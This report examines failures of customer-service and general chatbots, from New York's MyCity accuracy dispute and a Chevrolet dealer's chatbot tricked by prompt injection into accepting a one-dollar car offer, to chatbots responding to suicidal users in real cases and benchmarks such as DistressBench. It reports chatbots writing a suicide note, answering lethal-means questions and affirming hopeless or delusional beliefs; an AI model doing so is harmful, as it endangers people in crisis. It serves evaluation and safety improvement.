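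The city's technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors found that the office had divided the number of good answers by the number of prompts on record instead of the larger number of questions asked. The corrected accuracy for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. These figures still rely on the office's own grading, which left out answers marked as having "Room for Improvement".

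They also disagreed about how satisfied users were. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfied. The technology office preferred to divide the negative ratings by the total number of questions, which gives a little over 2%. Neither figure is a good estimate. The auditors' may be too high because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, but the office's method counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

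Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February. Mamdani presented the removal as a budget saving. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot.

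Fairly cheap testing would have caught the original errors. City lawyers could have listed the rules that businesses most often break, written the correct answers, and had several people ask the chatbot about each rule in different words and languages before launch and after every change. When the auditors recommended such structured testing, the technology office said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The auditors could not tell from the summary whether the test had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

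### Unsafe recipes: Pak'nSave's meal planner

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered a tool that used a language model to write recipes for whatever leftovers users listed. The early recipes were strange but edible, such as a vegetable stir-fry with chocolate biscuits. Then people began to enter cleaning products. The Guardian reported that August that the tool had recommended, as a refreshing drink, a mixture that would have given off a poisonous gas. It had also suggested sandwiches made with poison and glue.

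The tool was built to turn a list of ingredients into an appetising recipe, and it treated every word in the ingredients box as an ingredient. An ordinary input filter would not necessarily help. The name of a cleaning product is harmless on a supermarket's website, and so is a cheerful description of a drink. The danger comes from combining them, and a filter that looks for abusive or violent language will miss that.

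No one was reported hurt, and the people who published the recipes knew what they had typed. The company said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately and that it would keep adjusting its controls. The website already carried a notice that no human reviewed the recipes. NEDA's chief executive had similarly complained about "bad actors" two months earlier. The excuse is stronger here, because someone planning dinner would not enter bleach by accident. It would be weaker if the user were a child or had misread a label.

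Pak'nSave could have prevented this more easily than most companies, because a supermarket's catalogue already separates food from everything else it sells. The tool could have accepted only items from the food section. Checking ingredients against a fixed list doesn't require a language model, so no prompt could override it. This would not make every recipe safe, though, because undercooked kidney beans and rice left warm for too long can also make people ill. A sincere user is much more likely to get a recipe with too short a cooking time than one containing bleach, and much less likely to notice the problem.

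### Output that users provoke: DPD and the one-dollar car

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp tried to use the chatbot of the British parcel firm DPD to find a missing parcel. It couldn't tell him where the parcel was or give him a number to call. He then asked it to tell a joke, write a poem about a useless chatbot and swear. It did all three and also criticised DPD. His screenshots spread widely. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and switched off the AI part of the chat.

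A month earlier, people had discovered that a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website that would discuss almost anything. One visitor told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer, then offered one dollar for a large new car. The chatbot accepted. The dealer took the chatbot down and didn't sell him the car.

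Both chatbots failed because a model receives the deployer's instructions and the customer's messages as one text. Training teaches the model to give the deployer's instructions more weight, but it does not always do so. It may therefore follow a customer's message that looks like an instruction. Engineers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

The two provoked replies embarrassed the companies but misled no one. Beauchamp asked for the swearing, and the man with the dollar offer knew that he had dictated its terms. To separate such pranks from the failures at Cursor and MyCity, it helps to ask whether a customer who wanted honest help could have received the same answer and believed it. By that standard, the serious failure at DPD came before the poem. The chatbot could neither give Beauchamp information about his missing parcel nor transfer him to a person, though few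 people would have shared a screenshot of that exchange.

These failures need different safeguards. A word filter on the output would have stopped most of the swearing, and a short set of provocative test messages, run after every update, might have shown DPD that the update had broken something. The car dealer's best protection was that its chatbot could not sell anything. A chatbot that quotes prices should take them from the sales system, never from the conversation. If a chatbot can issue refunds or change orders, someone could use the trick played on the dealer's chatbot to steal, so the tools themselves have to enforce limits, such as a maximum amount that nothing written in the chat can raise.

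Pranks still matter to deployers, because a chatbot's tendency to agree with users also affects people who mean no harm. A traveller might write, "I can send the form in afterwards, can't I?", and the chatbot may say yes even if no such policy exists. Unlike the prankster who got a chatbot to agree to a one-dollar sale, the traveller believes the answer and books the flight.

### What organisations change afterwards

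Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations and authorities respond when AI systems fail. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with each entry represented by a single news article. A language model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into types. The model found a response in 6,902 entries, of which they classified 6,893. The figures below are shares of these 6,893 entries and vary between collections. One entry can fall under several types.

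| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or switching off the system, or limiting its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or restrictions on selling the system | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

The press reports investigations considerably more often than restrictions on the system that failed. The entries cover many kinds of AI, including driverless cars and faked videos, and the study doesn't give separate shares for customer service. It also counts announcements as responses, even if nothing followed. Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because the press rarely reports an organisation's silence.

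Using only one article per incident also means the data can miss what a company did to fix its chatbot. In the AI Incident Database, one of the three collections, that article is the first report linked to the incident. The first report on MyCity came out in March 2024 and quoted a city spokesperson who promised to keep upgrading the tool. It was published almost two years before the city switched the chatbot off. Any article is likely to miss engineering work, since companies seldom publish changes to a system prompt or a search index, so a company that repaired its chatbot thoroughly may appear in the data only as having "investigated".

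In these cases, how quickly an organisation acted had little to do with how badly its chatbot's answers could hurt someone. DPD and the car dealer quickly removed their chatbots over jokes, and NEDA removed Tessa just as quickly over advice that was dangerous. New York left its chatbot online after it had misstated the law on evictions. Cursor and New York both added warnings, which were the easiest change to make. Warnings leave customers to check the answers themselves, though they usually contacted the organisation because they didn't know the answer.

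### What reaches the press

None of this gives a failure rate, because incident databases record only failures that somebody noticed, published and submitted, and don't count the conversations that went well. The databases also differ in which failures they include. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two of the collections that Popchanovska and colleagues used. One had 20 and the other 16, and only six appeared in both. With so little overlap, both collections are probably missing a great many incidents.

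Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot that swears makes a good screenshot. Cursor's customers were programmers who were suspicious of an odd rule and could compare notes on a forum. Someone wrongly told that they missed a refund deadline will often just accept it, so no incident is recorded, even though that person, unlike the prankster at the car dealer, has lost money.

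Only the deployer can do better, by having people who know the rules check the answers in a random sample of its own conversations. Of the organisations discussed here, New York came closest to publishing such figures, but its auditors disputed how it had calculated them.

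## How do people in distress come to be harmed by a chatbot not meant for them?

Accidental misuse usually happens when someone in distress contacts a company about a practical problem and a chatbot answers. Someone who has lost their electricity, for example, will contact the electricity company whatever state they are in, and a message to its chatbot may be the first time they admit that they can't cope.

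### Why people confide in whatever answers

Practical trouble and despair often come together. In 2025, users of Text About It, a text line run by the Irish youth charity spunout, were struggling with gambling, housing and loneliness as well as immediate crises, according to the Irish Examiner's *Text helpline sees record number of struggling people make contact* (2026). A gambler in trouble also has to deal with a bank, and a tenant in arrears with a landlord or council. People who are ill deal with insurers and benefits offices, and bereaved people have accounts to close.

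Chatbots also answer when most offices are shut, such as on Sunday night. That is the busiest time for spunout's line, and most young people who use it do so when their regular support is unavailable, Her.ie (2026) reported. Samaritans (2026), the charity that runs the best-known British crisis line, lists other attractions of chatbots, such as privacy, no cost and no stigma. It adds that more than half a million people referred for NHS talking therapy in 2025 never reached the top of the waiting list.

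Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis, most of them to ChatGPT. About a third had no professional or friend they could reach at the time, about a third feared being judged, and others did not want to be a burden. The most common trigger was trouble or loss involving someone close. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts. More than half had never tried a helpline. The researchers recruited through a mental-health charity and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis, so the survey helps explain why people turn to AI but not how many do.

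These people also chose to use a chatbot, whereas an electricity customer is given one by the company. In both cases, the person is writing late at night and no human is there who might judge them. But customers have often logged in under their own names, and some will hold back because they don't know what the company would do with the information.

### How common are crisis disclosures?

The best figures are for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI also estimated that explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of messages, and that possible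 signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users.

OpenAI warns that these are first estimates. The conversations are so rare that a small change in how the company detects them can change the result a lot.

These percentages don't apply directly to a shop or a bank. The 0.15% is a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a week, and one person may write to it dozens of times in that week about anything. A bank's customer might use its chatbot twice a year to ask about a charge. The share also depends heavily on why people get in touch. Suicide came up in 16.9% of conversations on spunout's text line from June 2020 to June 2025, according to spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026). That is more than a hundred times OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI's is a share of users rather than conversations. A chatbot for shoe returns presumably gets far fewer disclosures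 than ChatGPT, while one that handles debt collection could get more. No bank, shop or utility seems to have published a count.

Even if few customers disclose a crisis, a large company can receive many such messages. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 2,000 contains a crisis disclosure. A company with 100,000 conversations a month would receive 50 of them. But a manager who read 500 conversations at random would have a 78% chance of finding none, and might conclude that customers don't disclose crises to the chatbot.

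Detection is hard for the same reason. If a filter caught 90% of the disclosures and wrongly flagged 1% of all other conversations, it would find 45 of the 50 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 23 would be real. That hardly matters if an alert just adds a crisis line's number to the reply. But if every alert calls in a member of staff, the company will be tempted to make the filter less sensitive, which would make it miss more people.

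### A message to the electricity company

An invented example shows how a chatbot can fail to recognise a person's distress and then fail to connect them to a human. At 11.40 on a Saturday night, a man writes to his electricity supplier's chatbot that the power is off, that his wife did the bills and she died in March, and that he doesn't suppose it matters much longer. The chatbot says it is sorry about the power cut and asks for his account number. It finds an unpaid balance and offers to spread it over six months. He replies that he won't be here in six months. That answer doesn't match any payment option, so the chatbot says it is transferring him to a colleague. The billing team went home at eight, so nobody replies, and the chat closes after twenty minutes.

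The chatbot first failed by missing an indirect cue. The man said he wouldn't be here in six months, which a customer about to move house might also say, and he never used the word "suicide". A trained person would have asked what he meant. Ajmani and colleagues describe a similar test of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The user mentioned losing a job and then asked for a list of places that could be dangerous to a suicidal person, and the model supplied it. Detecting distress may no longer be the weakest point. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help.

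The second failure was that the chatbot transferred the man to a queue that no one was staffing. This may be worse than no transfer, because he waited for someone who was never going to come. The chatbot should have been programmed with the team's hours, and it should have given him the number of an open crisis line before trying any transfer.

Not everyone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts wants to be transferred to a human. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who might use AI for emotional support, asked participants to rank six replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. They preferred a reply that acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. They were divided over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

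The researchers also calculated a score that is positive when someone prefers resources or a handoff to further conversation. It averaged +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk. On average, the people most at risk therefore had almost no preference between the two. This is a reason for deployers to offer a human and keep the chat open if the customer declines.

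A chatbot told to stay on its subject might have failed the man sooner. Deployers often give this instruction, which is a sensible defence against pranks like those at DPD and the car dealer. But such a chatbot might have answered his first message by saying it could only help with questions about his account. That answer is true, so a test for wrong answers would not catch it, but it ends the conversation. The deployer has to write an exception for signs of danger and keep any referral up to date. CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care, found a chatbot giving out the old number of the US suicide lifeline after 988 had replaced it.

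### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

A chatbot's name or role can lead people to expect more than it provides. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health-policy analyst, used ChatGPT in late 2024 to find recipes, edit her CV and think of names for a puppy. She also gave it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told CrisisTalk that help with recipes and fitness had led to life coaching and then therapy. Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents learned of the conversations months later, when a friend looked through her laptop.

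Reiley shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR, which described it in August 2026. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, "Harry" introduced itself as her personal therapist and answered questions about psychiatric drugs. When she told it she had suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including seeing a professional and calling 988. It twice refused to write her a suicide note but wrote one the third time she asked.

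Rottenberg also had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. Reiley says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to act, as a therapist would have. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought it should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. The coding scheme of *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) similarly separates questions about immediate danger from questions about who else knows and what makes it hard to reach out, and a chatbot that only repeats a phone number asks neither kind.

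Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have told the people around her more and "might be alive today". OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. The company said that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care and that it had continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses. The parents decided not to sue.

The log is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but we can't tell from it whether Rottenberg would otherwise have told someone. Shame had already kept her from telling her parents and her best friend. Many of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed took a helpful step after using AI, such as contacting a friend, so a chatbot does not always replace human help, but such a survey can only include people who survived.

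Rottenberg chose this role for ChatGPT, but a bank's customers can't choose whether its chatbot has a human name and a caring manner.

### Agreement with hopeless or delusional views

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and in a crisis that can mean agreeing that things are hopeless. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, with simulated users. One chatbot, in the role of a friend, praised an elderly widow's preparations for suicide as loving and practical, and gave no crisis resource in 20 exchanges. In another conversation, a content filter intervened, but the chat continued and the user still got no crisis resource.

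The same tendency can strengthen a delusion. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A customer service chatbot would probably show less curiosity. If a customer wrote that the neighbours were putting thoughts in his head through the router, a broadband company's chatbot might apologise and book an engineer.

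The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that general-purpose chatbots flatter people because the companies that make them want users to stay engaged. OpenAI says holding people's attention is not its goal. Most companies want their customer-service conversations to be short, so their chatbots are more likely to cut a conversation with a distressed customer short than to prolong it. Customer-service chatbots can still agree too readily, because they often use the same underlying models as general-purpose ones.

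### Long conversations and the death of Adam Raine

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but a likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, and weeks of intimate messages can outweigh its training and instructions. The company also said its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

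OpenAI published that admission on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued it. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April 2025. In their complaint, his parents say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They say it discouraged him from telling his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help with a suicide note.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. Much of this is compatible with the parents' account, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion. It is much harder to establish whether the chatbot's answers changed what Raine did, and the chat log alone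 is not enough to do so.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations. Most customer-service chats are too short for reliability to decline in this way. The risk is greater for a charity chatbot whose users come back every week, as Tessa's did. A company's chatbot can instead start afresh each time, so it will have no record that a customer disclosed suicidal thoughts the night before.

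### Trusted Contact

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature, added in May 2026, that can alert someone the user knows. An adult user names another adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If the staff agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

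Trusted Contact can help only if the user has set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other users, and ChatGPT had told none of them about the feature. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about it, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it only confirmed that the feature existed after she insisted. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress. The company reports "good adoption" but has given NPR no numbers.

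The experts NPR consulted cautiously welcomed it. People in Whiteside's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. She noted that a user can switch to another account, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a prompt from a chatbot would persuade people who already believe they are a burden.

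Few service desks could copy the feature, because it needs trained reviewers at all hours. And someone who contacts an electricity company about a bill won't have named anybody in advance.

### When the referral works

Some people follow a chatbot's advice to contact a helpline. In October 2026, spunout said AI chatbots were referring more young people to its text line, and that these young people arrived "at a higher rate of distress" (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). They take longer to calm, and the service brings in the emergency services if it can't calm them.

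There are at least three possible explanations. Chatbots may suggest a helpline only when someone is already in serious danger, in which case this pattern is what sensible referrals would produce. Young people may spend so long with a chatbot that they reach human help late. Or the conversation itself may have made them worse. Spunout sees only those who followed the advice, so it can't tell from its experience which explanation is right. Still, a company whose chatbot gives out a helpline's number is adding to that helpline's work, and should at least warn the helpline before launch.

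### What incident counts for self-harm show

Reports linking chatbots to self-harm rose steeply between 2024 and 2025. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two public databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They then estimated how many such conversations took place.

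| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: instances of harm, as counted by a language model | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

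The increase from two instances to at least 10,014 is an artefact. Nearly all of it comes from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about a review of harmful chatbot personas. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual people. The 77 entries in the OECD's collection similarly reduce to three cases.

Even a clean count would depend on how many people use chatbots and how readily journalists report harm, as well as on how often harm occurs. Mengesha and colleagues tried to account for the growth in use. They estimated, with only medium confidence, that the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds while the share of conversations with one fell from 60% to about a third. When they simulated the uncertainty, harm per conversation fell while use rose in 58.6% of runs, and the trend was unclear in another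 31.6%.

The totals in the millions are probably much too high. They rely on OpenAI's tests of conversations chosen because its models were likely to fail at them. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. The researchers also assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The fall in the rate is more believable than the rate itself, since OpenAI's models did improve on those tests.

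The estimates are for general-purpose chatbots, and the case counts also include companion chatbots. A bank or a utility can't learn from either how often its own chatbot fails someone.

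## How well do current chatbots respond to a person at risk of suicide?

To respond well to someone at risk of suicide, a chatbot must notice the danger, ask about it, withhold information that could help the person die, and get them to human help. The best current models usually notice the danger and withhold such information. They are less reliable at getting the person to human help, and researchers have barely tested whether they ask about the danger. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests of general-purpose and companion chatbots with fictional users, because it would be unethical to send a person in crisis to a chatbot that might fail them.

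### DistressBench

The most detailed test is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. It uses 718 English conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply names a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own.

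The clinicians also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. For example, a reply that meets criteria worth 90 of a possible 120 points scores 75%. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models from ten developers. The best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Model answers that clinicians had edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist, so this is not a measure of how a counsellor would do. The models' scores varied greatly with the type of criterion:

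| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contains nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives concrete sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row, on disclaimers, matters less than it seems to. Every checklist includes this criterion because the drafting instructions required it, not because clinicians had found disclaimers important. The low scores for calming the situation are more worrying. Several models responded warmly in more than 85% of cases but still did little to reduce the danger. The models also did no better when the person was planning suicide or acting on a plan than when the person was only thinking about it.

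Long replies have an advantage on a checklist because they have more room to meet each item. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a simple correction for length moves it from first place to seventh. The correction may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. But the score doesn't reflect that a person in crisis may not read 747 words.

### Companion products at two stages of a crisis

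While DistressBench tests models, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, tested six products through their public interfaces in mid-2026. A language model played six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages, first thinking about suicide and then planning it. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 exchanges. GPT-5.4 then counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care or helping with a suicide plan.

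| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and the therapist was no safer than the other two, although its users would have more reason to trust it. The products' results also changed in different ways when users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6 to 18.

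Six experts approved the definitions of these behaviours, but a single language model applied them to the transcripts. The model may have marked more harm at the planning stage because those conversations were more explicit. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and the companion products is too large for this to explain. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one of the harmful behaviours in 46.7% of its conversations.

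### Noticing the danger

Most current models notice a crisis when the person describes it clearly. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in March and April 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 psychiatric cases to the researchers' specifications, and a psychiatrist on the team checked them all. The cases covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems, at four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. Each chatbot read one message containing all the relevant facts and chose a level.

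The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, the chatbot advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, which treated the problem as serious but was too slow for an emergency. The reason it gave was often that the person did not actively intend suicide and was not violent, even though they could no longer keep themselves safe. It also rated its confidence as high every time, so a deployer could not use that rating to identify these errors.

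Real messages are much harder for chatbots to respond to than the test messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included everything that mattered. The invented widower who wrote to his electricity company, by contrast, never mentioned suicide. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) makes the same distinction, quoting Grin Lord, chief executive of Mpathic, who says that people mostly show risk "through subtle behaviors over time" that clinicians find obvious.

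A chatbot can recognise that a person is at risk of suicide and still reply unsafely. In the Singapore test, Grok recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations and did serious harm in nearly as many. Among the general-purpose chatbots, recognition was only weakly linked to safer behaviour. A deployer that checks only whether its chatbot detects distress can therefore get a good result from a dangerous system.

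Some models miss the crisis altogether. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model in DistressBench, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising one. Deployers may still choose older or smaller models like this because they are cheap or can run on the deployers' own computers.

### Asking about it

A trained person who suspects that someone is at risk asks whether they are thinking of suicide, have a plan and are safe now. The trained person uses the answers to decide what help is right.

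The main tests can hardly measure how well a chatbot draws out information by asking questions. In the triage study, the message already contains all the information, so the chatbot has nothing to ask. Weilnhammer and colleagues themselves call for tests in which the chatbot must draw the information out. In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so even an excellent question gets no answer, and the judges score only the final reply. Tests that measure whether a chatbot answered a question would presumably score the reply "Are you safe right now?" as a failure to answer.

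The Singapore test comes closer, because its simulated users respond to what the chatbot writes. In one conversation at the planning stage, a general-purpose model asked about immediate intent before offering local help and talking about the person's family. But the scoring doesn't separately measure whether chatbots ask such questions, so the test gives us only a good example. VERA-MH, a test that Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked against human ratings, also uses simulated conversations.

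This gap matters for a front-line chatbot because customers contact it about something else and will mostly only hint at a crisis. A chatbot that can recognise a full description of a crisis may never get one unless it asks.

### Withholding dangerous information

In the best-known test of whether chatbots withhold risky answers, from 2025, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated how risky it would be to answer each one, and the researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The study compares the chatbots' responses with the clinicians' risk ratings, because the clinicians did not answer the questions themselves.

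Euronews (2025) reported on a study of three chatbots. All three refused to directly answer questions with very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk appropriately. Answers to questions between these two levels were inconsistent. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said that ChatGPT answered one high-risk question, about which means are the most lethal, every time.

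*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 30 questions to newer models in March 2026 and added Grok and Llama. In the consumer apps, the chatbots directly answered 4.6% of the very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of the high-risk ones, so the problem in the middle of the scale remained.

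The researchers count some harmless answers as direct. For example, if someone asks how to get a prescription medicine, a reply that they need to see a doctor counts as direct. The very-high-risk group contains only about six questions, so one badly handled question can change its percentage a lot. The study measures how readily a model answers, so judging the harm requires reading the individual replies.

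Newer models are much less likely to encourage suicide. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Recent models still reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

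Most of the remaining harmful replies occur when the person presents the danger as a task. The recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when the details pointed to the user's own plans, and sometimes helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026), an article on the Transluce findings, adds that chatbots now often urge the person to seek support and then, in the same reply, supply the harmful content they asked for. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for a helpline number.

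Chatbot companies have made progress on suicide, but researchers at Northeastern University concluded that they had not extended those safeguards to eating disorders or nearly any other mental-health condition. The researchers got eight popular chatbots to give detailed harmful information about subjects such as drug doses with very little prompting, according to the university's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

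### Getting the person to human help

The main finding of DistressBench is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, its reply left out at least one source of help or safety step that clinicians had specified. The strongest model did so in 15.9% of such conversations. The research that Nix reported in TIME on 9 October 2026 is almost certainly DistressBench, which came out that month with the same finding.

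The 35.3% includes replies that gave an incomplete referral as well as those that gave none. Rein and colleagues took a random 200 of these replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route to help. If the sample is typical, a model that fully recognised the crisis gave no route to help in about one conversation in fifty. The usual fault was a vague or incomplete referral, such as one that named a general helpline but left out the safety step the situation needed.

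That estimate leaves out about a third of all the conversations, in which the model did not meet every criterion for recognising the crisis. It also does not show that in 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply. The person can still scroll up to find it, but someone who becomes ready to call only at the end may need to see it again.

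Models often leave out the referral even though they can recognise a better reply when told what to look for. The researchers showed 22 of the models one of their own failed replies beside one that met the missed criterion. The models nearly always picked the better reply when given the criterion, but mostly chose their own without it. This suggests that deployers could improve replies by giving clear instructions about referrals, although choosing between two finished replies is easier than writing a good one.

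Older results were worse. A 2025 study tested 29 publicly available chatbots, 24 intended for mental-health care and five general-purpose (Scienceline, *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds*, 2026). The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that 14 of the 29 (48.28%) entirely failed to direct a suicidal user to emergency services. None met the study's full standard, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary of published tests on an app vendor's website. A label such as "for mental health" was therefore no evidence that a chatbot could handle a suicidal user.

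In simulated chats with teenagers, published in October 2025, general-purpose chatbots gave no appropriate referral in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse (Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*). In the Singapore test in 2026, companion chatbots referred simulated users who were thinking about suicide to crisis help in 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots.

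A referral also has to work where the person lives. A reporter for The Verge tested this from London by telling a range of chatbots that he was in distress. Almost all of them gave him helplines for other countries, told him to look one up himself, or refused to engage, and one ignored his message. This was one person's test and does not establish a failure rate, but nobody seems to have published a larger test that checks helpline numbers country by country. DistressBench cannot test referrals in other countries because its criteria assume American services.

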